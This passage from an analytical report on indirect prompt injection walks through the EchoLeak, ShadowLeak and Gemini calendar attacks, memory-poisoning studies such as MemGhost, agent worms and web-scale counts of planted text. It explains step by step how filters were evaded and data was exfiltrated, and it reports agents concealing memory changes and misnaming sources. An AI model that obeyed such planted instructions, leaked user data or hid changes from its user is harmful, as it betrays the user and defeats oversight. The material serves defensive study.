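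A strict threshold would also remove many honest pages. The researchers chose theirs using a separate set of queries, picking the value that caught the most malicious pages while withholding at most 0.5% of clean ones. On new queries, it withheld 0.59–0.65% of clean results, slightly over the limit. Even with an average this low, the filter can harm an individual publisher if it keeps rejecting the same honest site.

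For the main test, the team used 300 scientific claims as queries and built four kinds of malicious page for each. Keyword search put the malicious page in the top ten 94.1% of the time without the filter and 15.8% of the time with it. The filter also achieved a reduction of about 83% for the other two search methods, and it hardly changed the ranking of genuine results. A filter that looked only for spam would have blocked about as many malicious pages but done much more damage to ordinary results. One that looked only for instructions left 41.7% of the malicious pages in the top ten.

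These results are encouraging for a fairly simple filter, but the test conditions favored it. All four kinds of page had appeared during development, and no attacker revised a page after learning how the filter worked. The search methods did not include the modern embedding models that Chang and colleagues attacked. Some malicious pages got through more easily than others, particularly those whose instructions read like ordinary questions. Up to half of the pages in one such category still reached the top ten.

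Zhou and colleagues also tested whether removing the malicious pages stopped models from following the instructions planted in them. They gave two small models 104 cases in which the malicious page had reached the top five, with and without the filter. The filter removed the page in 83 of them. But the researchers could not confirm that either model had followed the planted instruction in any case, even without the filter. Four cases in each condition were too ambiguous to judge. The scoring was also weaker than planned, because two human reviewers were unavailable and the team settled on automated checks after seeing preliminary results. Testing whether the filter reduces successful attacks would require models and instructions for which some attacks succeed without it.

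## From an obeyed instruction to stolen data or a false answer

Once a model has obeyed a planted instruction, the harm depends on what the surrounding software lets it do. Dana's assistant could pass her files to a stranger because it can send mail. If her employer had also connected it to a payment system, a slightly different line in the newsletter could cost the firm money. Both attacks take about the same effort, so the people who choose the assistant's permissions largely determine how much an attacker can achieve.

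### A program with two masters

The "confused deputy" to which David C compared language models dates from 1988. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and name a file where it should write debugging notes. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the engineers had given it permission to write files in its own directory, which held the billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the notes. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

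Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it. When the compiler opened a file, it couldn't indicate which authority it was using. He considered having it check for the billing file's name, but other files in the directory were sensitive too, and some customers might have good reason to write there. The code had been correct until the engineers added the extra permission.

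Tymshare's first fix let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred "capabilities", references that identify a file and grant the right to use it. A customer could then give the compiler only files that the customer was allowed to change.

The compiler took only a file name from the customer, but Dana's assistant can take a whole plan of action from a stranger's email. Letting the assistant choose between authorities would not help much, because the model would have to identify whose request it was carrying out, and Ye and colleagues' experiments on roles show that models do this unreliably.

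### Three conditions for theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three things that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world.

The last condition is easy to underestimate because an agent can meet it without a tool for sending mail. Loading an image can be enough. A web address can carry extra text after the site's name, and the site's owner can record the full address of every request. If an assistant's answer includes an image from the attacker's site, with Dana's budget figure in the image's address, her browser sends the figure to the attacker when it tries to load the image, even if no such image exists.

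Willison listed 17 cases in which researchers had reported this kind of theft from real products, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel that carried the data out. This stops the theft, but the model may still follow the planted instruction and give a false answer.

Vendors can do less to protect people who combine tools from several suppliers, since one tool may provide the private data and another a way to send it out. Willison also described a single GitHub connector that met all three conditions, because it could read bug reports from strangers, open private repositories and propose public changes to code.

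An agent that meets all three conditions is exposed, but an attack works only if the model obeys the injected instruction, and models differ enormously in how often they do. Willison's claim that an attacker could "easily trick" such an agent was therefore too strong as a general rule.

### EchoLeak, from email to outgoing request

EchoLeak met all three conditions without any tool for sending mail. Aim Labs found the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025, and it became CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email an employee. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described how Aim Labs' attack worked:

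1. An outsider's email arrives. Microsoft used a classifier to keep prompt injections away from the model, but the researchers had written the email as if to its human recipient and never mentioned AI. The classifier let it through, which supplied the untrusted content.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an unrelated question, perhaps about the firm's leave policy. The researchers had covered many office topics in one long email because they assumed that Copilot's search ranked each passage separately. The search puts one of those passages, with the instruction attached, into the context beside the firm's own documents.
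3. Copilot follows the instruction to pick out the most sensitive information in its context. This step uses the access to private data.
4. Copilot writes that information into the address of an image and includes the image in its answer. It normally removed links and images that pointed outside the firm, but the filter did not recognise a less common way of writing them. This step begins to open the way out.
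5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. The Copilot page accepted images only from approved sites, but one of those sites was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The service passed the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server, which completed the way out.

The employee would have seen at most a broken image. The attacker also asked the email's reader not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not list the email as a source.

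*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024, which Microsoft fixed that July. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link, and the attacker received the data only if the user clicked the link. EchoLeak was "zero-click" because it needed no click, but it still ran only when the employee asked Copilot a question that brought up the email.

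The attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation so far and any documents the search had found. That was much less than everything the employee could open. But the email stayed in the mailbox, where Copilot could retrieve it again when answering a later question.

Ravia called this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He thought the clearest warning sign was an outside email that referred to information it didn't contain. This is probably a better sign than suspicious wording, because an attacker has to ask for the data somehow. But legitimate emails also do this, so a filter that blocked every such request would interfere with ordinary work. A caterer, for example, might ask Dana to check a menu against her list of attendees. Aim Labs had a commercial interest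 in the idea because it had built a product to detect these violations.

### What Microsoft fixed, and whether anyone used the flaw

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, so customers had to do nothing. Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed it on June 11. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on published accounts, Reddy and Gujral (2025) say that Microsoft began removing the overlooked link format and embedded images from outside content. They add that the company reportedly gave customers options to keep external messages out of Copilot in some contexts. Those options would reduce an organisation's exposure to strangers' text, but Copilot might then miss a genuine quote from a supplier.

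Microsoft told Aim Labs that the flaw had affected no customers. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a copy of the official record, includes an assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none" and is dated three days after publication. Microsoft was well placed to look for evidence because Copilot and Teams both ran on its systems, but neither account describes how Microsoft checked.

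EchoLeak's severity scores measure how serious a successful attack would be, not whether one took place. Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10, assuming that the attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component and alter some data. The US National Vulnerability Database assumed neither and gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in general use, but they too report no attacks on customers.

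### ShadowLeak and the missing record

EchoLeak depended on the victim's browser to make the final request, but *ShadowLeak*, an attack the security company Radware described a few months later, did not. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that spends up to half an hour reading sources before writing a report. Users could connect Deep Research to Gmail and let it browse the web, which together met all three of Willison's conditions.

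The researchers sent an email that looked like routine news about a company restructuring but contained instructions that an attacker could hide from a human reader. When the user asked for research on that day's mail, the agent read this email along with a genuine one from the personnel department. It took an employee's name and address from the genuine email and opened a URL on the attacker's site that included both.

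The attack worked only after several failed attempts. The agent refused a plain instruction to send the data out, as well as one presented as the user's own request. In other attempts, it searched for information about the suspicious address instead of opening it. The researchers made progress partly by reading the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, which helped them find out what its tools could do. The successful email claimed that the agent had full authorisation and persuaded it to disguise the personal details before sending them, so only a meaningless string reached later checks.

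Radware reports that this version succeeded every time in repeated tests, but doesn't say how many tests it ran. The earlier failures show that Deep Research had some resistance to planted commands. The researchers overcame it by revising the email and watching how the agent reacted, which an attacker could also do with their own account.

In EchoLeak, the employee's browser sent the request, so a company that recorded its staff's web traffic had some chance of finding it later. But the record would have shown a visit to a Microsoft address, which is normal in an office that uses Teams. In ShadowLeak, the agent opened the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers. The stolen data left without passing through the employee's computer or the company's network, so the company's security software could neither block the request nor record it.

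An investigator at the company might still find the hostile email. Gmail's records might also show that ChatGPT had read the mailbox, but the user had asked it to do that. The company would need OpenAI's logs to learn where the data went, so clean company logs would be weak evidence that nobody had stolen anything. The route was also less restricted than EchoLeak's. According to Radware, ChatGPT limited the sites from which it would display images, but the researchers found no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open.

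Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on September 3. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the case is not evidence of a campaign against real victims. Similarly, *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), from the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, describes a flaw that "could have" led directly to harm.

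### Harm without any theft

An attacker who wants to deceive the user does not need a way to send data out. In July 2025, Marco Figueroa got Gemini to add a false security warning and a phone number to an email summary. Gemini could do this without looking up anything private or contacting anyone. It needed only the ability to write a summary, which every such product has.

The user would have completed the attack by calling the number and perhaps giving a password to whoever answered. The damage depends on what the user has access to and how far they trust the summary. Blocking the channels that carry data out would not have prevented the attack, because the false warning was in the answer the user had asked for. The forged quote in Dana's newsletter would work the same way, and records of outgoing traffic would show nothing wrong.

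### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) went further in *Invitation Is All You Need!* and had Gemini operate devices in an apartment. They attacked Gemini's web and mobile apps and the Gemini version of Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. The 14 scenarios that Schneier presented come from this research.

In most of the demonstrations, the attacker sent a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title. The instruction took effect only when the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. The team called this a "½-click" attack because it requires an action from the user, but one that many people take every day.

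Gemini divided its work among specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and another for devices in the home. Only a central model could start an agent, and the agents did not share context with each other, which should have kept a problem in the calendar from affecting devices in the home. But the calendar agent had to report the user's events to the central model, including the title of the invitation, which contained the planted instruction. This instruction was to wait for a routine reply such as "thank you". When the user typed one, the central model started the home agent, which opened the windows. Other invitations led it to turn on the boiler and the lights.

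This is Hardy's problem again, because the central model could both read strangers' invitations and control the home. On Android phones, it could also launch other apps. The researchers used this to start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, and to open a website that estimated the phone's location from its internet address. They also sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server and, in a separate attack by email, a message's subject line.

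The study rated 14 threats on a scale adapted from a car security standard. It describes new demonstrations of 11 of them. The other three are based on argument or on earlier work by others.

| Risk rating | Demonstrated in the study | Argued, or demonstrated by others |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows, taking information from emails | A worm that emails itself to the user's contacts |
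| Very high | Taking details of meetings | Phishing |
| High | Abusive messages, turning on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user | None |
| Medium | Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file | None |
| Low | None | False information saved in Gemini's memory |

Nassi and colleagues say that 73% of the threats carry a high to critical risk, although they gave that rating to ten of the 14 threats, which is 71%. Each rating combines likelihood with impact, which is the worst of four scores for money, daily life, safety and privacy. They scored opening the windows as critical because someone could photograph the user at home, and scored the risk of burglary one level lower, as "severe".

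The likelihood rating is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The calendar attacks scored 3 for equipment, opportunity and preparation time, and 2 for expertise, the knowledge required and what the user has to do. The average is 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely".

In these six scores, "very likely" means that someone with a laptop and the victim's email address could attempt the attack without much trouble. The scores don't measure how often Gemini obeys the instruction or how many people are trying the attack. To succeed, the attack also needed the invitation to appear in the calendar, which some settings prevent when the sender is a stranger, and the windows and boiler to be connected to Gemini. A stranger would have trouble knowing about those connections, but a former partner might know about them, and the study lists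 spouses, bosses and former friends among the possible attackers.

The team then estimated the risk with a set of proposed defences in place. They judged that an attacker would need more equipment, skill, inside knowledge and time, which lowered the average to 7 ÷ 6, or about 1.17. This is just under the cut-off of 1.2, so the attacks count as "unlikely". One more point on any of the six scores would make them "moderately likely" and raise the most harmful ones from medium risk back to high. The team did not test their estimate by attacking a defended system.

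Google learned of the attacks in February 2025 and asked for 90 days to respond. In a June statement, it said it had given the work high priority and had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injections. Google also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on its own products. However, the study gives no evidence of victims outside the team.

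Brodt and colleagues, who later analysed the Zoom attack as a form of spyware, add that it was not guaranteed to start, because it depended on Gemini retrieving the right invitation when the user asked about the calendar.

### What the 2026 disclosures add

Microsoft has continued to disclose flaws that could expose data through Copilot. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the security company's copy of a March record, describes an "AI command injection" that required some user action. A second STAR Labs record with the same title, from May, describes a flaw that, like EchoLeak, required none. In June, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another flaw, which Microsoft rated critical even though it required user action. According to all three records, nobody was known to have exploited the flaws.

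These records show that EchoLeak was not the last serious leak in the product, but they contain little information about planted text. "Command injection" also covers attacks on ordinary software, and the records do not specify whether the attacker's text arrived in an email, a document or some other way. Only the March record's description of the flaw mentions AI.

Zenity's attacks on AI browsers in August 2026 show how the possible damage has grown. EchoLeak could take what was in Copilot's context, while a hijacked browser agent could also spend the user's money. These attacks were demonstrations too, and a company can do little to check for itself whether anyone has used such a flaw against it. Microsoft published its June notice after fully fixing the service, told customers they didn't need to do anything, and gave them no signs of an attack to look for.

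## Planted instructions that persist in an assistant's memory

Deleting the EchoLeak email from the employee's mailbox would have stopped Copilot from retrieving it again. But if an assistant has copied an attacker's text into its own notes, it can load those notes in later sessions even after someone deletes the original.

### Three ways for planted text to wait

Planted text can sit in stored data, such as an email in Dana's mailbox, until her assistant reads it. Brodt and colleagues call this retrieval-dependent persistence, because it depends on Dana asking something that leads the assistant to retrieve the email.

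An instruction that the assistant has already read can take effect later, when some condition is met. The instruction in Nassi and colleagues' calendar invitation took effect when the user said "thank you". Until then, it was in the conversation's context, so starting a new conversation would have removed it.

The assistant can also save the text to memory. Products such as ChatGPT and Gemini add saved memories to every later conversation, whatever the user asks about. Brodt and colleagues call this retrieval-independent persistence.

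The Embrace The Red blog post *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes a security researcher's test of an attack on Gemini in late 2024. Gemini generally did not use its memory tool while processing untrusted data. The researcher uploaded a document about Albert Einstein that contained a hidden instruction, then asked for a summary. Gemini's summary included an instruction to save certain facts about the user if their next reply was "yes", "sure" or "no", and ended by offering to say more about Einstein. When the researcher accepted, Gemini treated the reply as permission to use the memory tool and recorded that the researcher was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat.

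Gemini's restriction applied when it read the document, but Gemini saved the memory one turn later. An attentive user could have caught the attack, since the condition was visible in the summary and Gemini displayed a notice when it saved the memory. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low.

### How one reading becomes a standing rule

Software stores an assistant's notes outside the model, so saving a note does not change the model's learned parameters. Copilot keeps a list of saved facts that the user can view. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, uses text files. It loads some of them, such as MEMORY.md, at the start of every session, and looks up others, such as daily notes, when they seem relevant.

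The agent usually maintains these files itself. It reads something, decides what to keep and writes a note, which becomes part of the context for its next decision. The note may not record where the information came from.

*ZoneClaw* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to catch up on six unread emails and update its memory. Three of the emails contained genuine details, including a travel code and a project's internal codename. Another, supposedly from the IT department, described a rule that all outgoing mail must be copied to an outside "compliance" address. The agent saved the rule in the same list as the genuine details. In a new session, it sent a colleague a message containing those details and blind-copied the attacker, as the rule required. Training a model to distrust incoming mail would have given less protection at that point, because the agent was following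 its own notes rather than reading a stranger's email.

An agent can also drop the conditions on a statement when saving it to memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a supplier's PDF whose payment instructions are valid only until June 30. If the agent saves the account details without the expiry date, it may pay an invoice into the wrong account in July.

An agent can save material from an attack it has resisted. When IronCore Labs, a security vendor, sent malicious emails to an OpenClaw agent running on GPT-5.4, the agent did not follow the instructions to forward private mail. But it copied parts of the attacks into its daily notes, sometimes word for word.

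A saved note can also give the attacker continuing control. Brodt and colleagues describe an October 2024 demonstration in which a web page planted a memory in ChatGPT that made it repeatedly fetch new instructions from a page on GitHub. The attacker could then change what ChatGPT did without reaching the user again.

### False notes the user never hears about

The most detailed test of this kind of attack is *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, the July 2026 study that gives the attacker one email and no view of the victim's agent. The researchers trained a small model, MemGhost, to write the emails, rewarding those that worked on an imitation agent they had built. An attack succeeded only if it met three conditions:

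1. The agent saved the false claim as something to use later.
2. Its visible reply did not reveal the attack or mention the change to its memory.
3. In a new session, the false note altered the agent's answer to a relevant question.

The researchers tested MemGhost on 56 false notes it had not seen in training. The notes covered health, money, security, the accuracy of information and disruption to the user's work. In background runs, where a scheduler starts the agent while the user is away, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases (49 of 56) against OpenClaw on GPT-5.4 and 71.4% (40 of 56) against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK on Sonnet 4.6. The rates fell to 75.0% and 48.2% in foreground runs, where the user asks the agent to check the mail and reads its reply.

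Five hand-written attacks, which openly asked the agent to save the claim and say nothing, never succeeded against either model. MemGhost got GPT-5.4 to save almost every false note, but the model sometimes mentioned the note in foreground runs. Sonnet 4.6 often declined to save the note, but when it saved one, the rest of the attack nearly always worked.

MiniMax-M2.5, a cheaper model, saved 98.2% of the notes in foreground runs, but the full attack succeeded only 21.4% of the time because the model tended to print its reasoning in its replies. The researchers concluded that attacks may be easier to hide in agents that show less of their work.

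As a simple defence, they also added a sentence to the user's request asking the agent to report what it had checked and done. The table compares foreground runs with and without this sentence.

| Agent and model | Note saved, ordinary request | Full success, ordinary request | Note saved, report requested | Full success, report requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 1.8% |
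| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 51.8% | 87.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 71.4% | 94.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8% | 48.2% | 33.9% | 23.2% |

Full success fell sharply, mostly because the agents disclosed what they had done. Three of the four agents still saved the false note in over two-thirds of cases, so the user would still have to read the report, notice the problem and delete the note. Sonnet 4.6 was the least likely to save a note but had the highest rate of full success when the user requested a report, because it disclosed fewer of the notes it saved.

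In every test, the agent read an inbox that already contained the malicious email, so the rates don't account for the chance that a spam filter would stop it. The researchers had also discarded 92 of their original 200 cases because the false note did not have the intended effect when they inserted it directly into OpenClaw's memory on GPT-5.4. This selection makes the third condition easier to meet, particularly for the agent with the 87.5% result. A language model judged the outcomes. The study did not follow any agent over weeks of use, when later notes might have displaced the false one.

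Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of systems, with 24 combinations of two agents, four kinds of memory software and three models, including GPT-5.5. They ran 310 cases on each combination. The agents stored the malicious content in 84.2% of cases, and in 59.6% of those it later caused the intended harm in a new session, for an overall success rate of 50.3%. To count an attack as successful, they required evidence of the harm, such as a record in an outside service, but did not require the agent to hide the change from the user. Some of the attacks arrived as direct instructions rather than in files, so the 50.3% covers more than passive injection.

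### Companies that ask to be remembered

Businesses have already tried to plant instructions about themselves in assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that it had found 50 prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies, in links from 60 days of email traffic. The companies worked in fields such as finance, health and law, and one was a security vendor.

The links were mostly behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. One prompt described an event-planning service as the leading platform in its field. If Dana clicked that button and her assistant saved the claim, it might recommend the service when she asked about venues months later, and she would have no reason to connect the recommendation to the click.

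Microsoft found that every case involved a real business rather than criminals, and traced the practice to free tools marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory". It counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked the buttons or how many assistants saved the claim. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft says some previously reported behaviours no longer occurred.

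The buttons are a borderline case of passive injection because the visitor has to click them. As in a passive attack, the company leaves its text on a website and never converses with the assistant, and the visitor probably doesn't read the instruction. But the text reaches the assistant as the visitor's own message, so the buttons strictly fall outside passive injection, as do other links that pre-fill a prompt. Microsoft notes that hidden instructions in emails, documents and web pages can also alter an assistant's memory, but the campaign it found did not use them.

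The saved claim could still make a later passive attack easier. Many of the websites had comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust what strangers post there.

### Messages that copy themselves

A planted instruction can also persist by spreading to other assistants. In a 2023 test with a mock mail system, Greshake and colleagues gave a model an email with instructions to send the same text to all the user's contacts, and the model produced the commands to do so. In March 2024, other researchers demonstrated Morris II, a laboratory worm that made email assistants copy its instructions into outgoing messages. Another assistant could then retrieve one of these messages and repeat the process.

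*AgentWorm* (2026) criticises Morris II for using simplified assistants and notes that such a worm stops when the assistants no longer retrieve its text. The paper's own attack spread between agents running on OpenClaw's real software. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes worms spreading between different agent products without any human action, through files the agents saved and later reloaded. These attacks involve systems closer to the products people use, but they are still researchers' demonstrations.

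Such a worm keeps growing only if each infected assistant infects more than one other on average. Suppose an infected mail assistant passes the text to an average of 0.6 other mail assistants and 0.5 coding agents, and an infected coding agent passes it to 0.6 other coding agents and 0.5 mail assistants. The worm would die out within either group alone, but across both groups each infection leads to 1.1 more. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* works through a similar example, also with invented rates, in which isolating the agents and protecting their memory cuts the growth factor from 1.092 to 0.381. Nobody has measured these rates for the assistants people use.

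### Finding the note and undoing it

To clean up a poisoned memory, someone has to know which notes came from the attacker. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a system that records, with each memory, the agent that created it, the interface it came through, a trust score, and a history of changes. Against MemGhost, the record would also have to identify the email that prompted the false note, because the victim's own agent wrote the note. Cryptographic signatures have the same weakness, since the agent could validly sign a note that an attacker had induced it to write.

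The software must keep this record from the start. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that without the record, an investigator can see what a note now contains but cannot trace how the note led to a past action. Asking the agent instead is unreliable. Microsoft suggests that users ask an assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, but the agent in the *ZoneClaw* example named the wrong file as the source of its copying rule.

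*memorywire* (2026) compares seven ways of cleaning a poisoned memory. Deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best, with a recovery score of 0.64. Detectors that inspected the notes' wording scored 0.036, little better than doing nothing, because they looked for typical injection phrases and leaked secrets rather than plausible falsehoods. The deletion method used *memorywire*'s own record of sources, so *memorywire*'s developers had an interest in the result.

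No automatic method could safely separate a malicious instruction from a genuine fact in the same note. If Dana's assistant had saved "the venue's deposit is £500, payable to the new account", deleting the note would remove both the false account and the deposit figure. *memorywire* sets such notes aside for a person to review. Chen and colleagues had agents try to repair their own memories, and in 56.1% of poisoned cases the agent removed the malicious content and kept all the genuine memories it was supposed to keep. Replacing an agent's built-in memory with other software changed that rate by up to 41.3 percentage points, but the attack's overall success rate by no more than 16.1 points.

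Users also need to see changes to memory when they happen. A notice from the application, like Gemini's, is safer than relying on the model to mention the change in its reply, since MemGhost's emails were trained to prevent the model from mentioning it. In the MemGhost study, the automatic monitor AgentDoG, which checks a record of the agent's actions against the user's request, missed 93.46% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40.38% of those on the Claude agent. The researchers recommend asking the user to confirm sensitive changes and keeping outside content separate from memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) proposes limiting what an agent may save and checking each memory again when the agent retrieves it.

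Undoing the damage requires a history of the memory and a log of when the agent used each note. *MemAudit* (2026), a method for tracing harmful behaviour back to the memories behind it, depends on such logs and becomes less effective when many notes are malicious. Deleting one note may leave a copy in the agent's daily files, and if the original email is still in the inbox, the agent could save the false claim again. Restoring an earlier version of the memory removes the attacker's rule along with any genuine notes made since, but it cannot take back messages the agent has already copied to the attacker.

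## How much planted text exists outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, usually against their own accounts or in simulated software. The 31 companies that put memory prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons were an exception, and they wanted recommendations rather than anyone's files. Several groups have searched web pages, résumés and emails for other text planted for AI systems. They found plenty, most of it crude, but hardly any confirmed victims.

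### Eight pages in a million

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed count. The researchers processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, mostly variations on telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. Many of these were in tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers checked which ones were addressed to an AI system. They grouped similar matches to judge them together, opened representative pages in a browser and reviewed the remaining cases one by one. That left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to 285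 hosts, about one in 87,000.

The group also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that index computers connected to the internet. This brought the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. Only the Common Crawl figures give a rate, because the searches of the other two services returned only pages that contained the phrases.

Much of the text is copied. The researchers grouped instances that differed by only a few words into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the total. The most common, an instruction to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Four of the ten most common templates each came from a single host, on between 359 and 548 pages. A site's operator can put the text on every page by adding one line to a shared page design, so the page count partly reflects the choices of a few operators.

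### Who planted it, and why

In the Common Crawl data, site operators had planted 80.6% of the instances on their own sites. A further 17.6% were in material that others supply to a platform, such as job adverts and marketplace listings. Only 1.8% were in users' comments and posts, the route Zenity used to take over an AI browser through a thread on X. These comments and posts appeared on 81 of the 285 hosts, so they affected a larger share of sites than of pages.

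The table gives the aims that Khodayari and colleagues inferred for all 15,387 instances. Some instances had more than one aim, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Instances | Hosts | Typical request to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page |
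| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain phrase in a job application |
| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 | Write only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal secret keys |

Thirteen instances, fewer than one in 1,000, were attempts to steal data, and nine of those were aimed only at the developer's confidential instructions. Another 157 contained commands meant to damage a computer or database.

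The paper classes disruption as offensive and the protection of content as defensive, but a page's owner may intend both. One page contained instructions for models to return random numbers, followed by a claim that anyone who trained on the page gave up their own intellectual property. Its owner presumably wanted to punish companies that collect web pages to train models. Crawlers and data scrapers were the main targets overall, and much of this text is therefore part of a dispute between publishers and AI companies. Dana's assistant could still read such a page and give her a useless summary, but the page's owner would gain nothing from her files.

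Human visitors would have seen very little of the planted text. About 70% of the instances were in places a browser never displays, such as page comments, structured data for search engines, and HTTP headers (the technical information a server sends ahead of a page). Headers alone held 7,887 instances. Most of the instructions in the body of the page were also hidden, usually by matching the text's colour to the background or covering it with something else. In all, 87% of the instances were invisible, and the researchers could confirm only 236 as visible. Most of the rest had disappeared by the time they looked.

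Some planted text lasts a long time. The Internet Archive held year-old copies of 8,620 of the Common Crawl pages, and 65.8% of those copies already contained an injection. But this method counts only text that survived until October 2025. About a third of the instructions in the body of a page had disappeared by January 2026, often because a job advert had expired or a form had changed. Planted text in general therefore probably disappears sooner than the 65.8% suggests.

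### What models did with the text they found

Khodayari and colleagues then took 100 different planted instructions, each from its own page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. The models ranged from a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to GPT-5.4. Each model received every page in four versions, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers read all the answers.

| Version of the page | What it contains | Model followed the instruction | Model gave no usable answer |
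|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words, without formatting | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | The page as a browser displays it, with its structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The underlying code, including comments and styling | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The code and the server's headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate was 8.0%, for the three smallest models on plain text. The larger groups of models followed 2.4–3.4% of instructions on plain text.

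The researchers attribute this to the clues that structure gives a model. In the HTML version, a model can detect that an instruction is inside a comment or that its author has made it invisible, and either is a reason to distrust it. Converting the page to plain text removes these clues, so the instruction looks like any other sentence.

The longer versions also exceeded some models' context limits, and a model that fails to produce a summary cannot follow the planted instruction. For this reason, Khodayari and colleagues warn against treating the low rates for HTML and raw responses as evidence of resistance. But excluding the failed runs raises the rates only to about 1.4% and 0.3%, so the failures explain little of the gap unless the injections on those pages were unusually effective.

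The plain-text figure of 3.9% may be too low as an estimate of how often models follow instructions they have read. Instructions in the server's headers appear only in the raw response, so if the 100 instructions included any of these, the models never received them in the other three versions.

These rates come from ordinary planted text, and skilled attackers succeed much more often. The models had no tools, so "following" an instruction meant only that the summary changed, for instance by switching to German. In six runs, the model warned about the instruction but still followed it.

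Together, the two halves of the study suggest a low risk from casual browsing. An assistant that summarised randomly chosen pages would find planted text on about eight in a million. If it followed the planted text 3.9% of the time, it would do so about once every three million pages. Real assistants don't choose pages at random, and the rate of planted text varies by site. The most popular sites had lower rates, while job listings and shopping sites had higher rates than other sites of similar popularity.

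### What a search for phrases leaves out

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. Their method could miss instructions in languages other than English, in disguised text or in images. Common Crawl also has little from sites that require a login, and it would not contain pages that a site shows only to AI agents. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes disguised injections on live websites, of the kind the count could miss.

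The largest gap is that a list of typical injection phrases would miss carefully written attacks, such as the EchoLeak email or Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's false claims of permission. A list broad enough to include such claims would also match a great many honest pages.

The search terms also influenced the researchers' findings about style of attack. A page usually entered the sample because it contained a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", so the share of instances that tried to replace the model's task outright would have been close to 99% whatever most attackers do. The reported figure of 99% therefore does little to support the researchers' inference that attackers prefer this approach to subtle persuasion.

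### Two reports from April 2026

Google searched the same archive, which adds two to three billion pages a month. It looked for common phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match and then had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote a business, and site owners telling assistants what to include in a summary. One site tried to send AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading, apparently to waste their resources.

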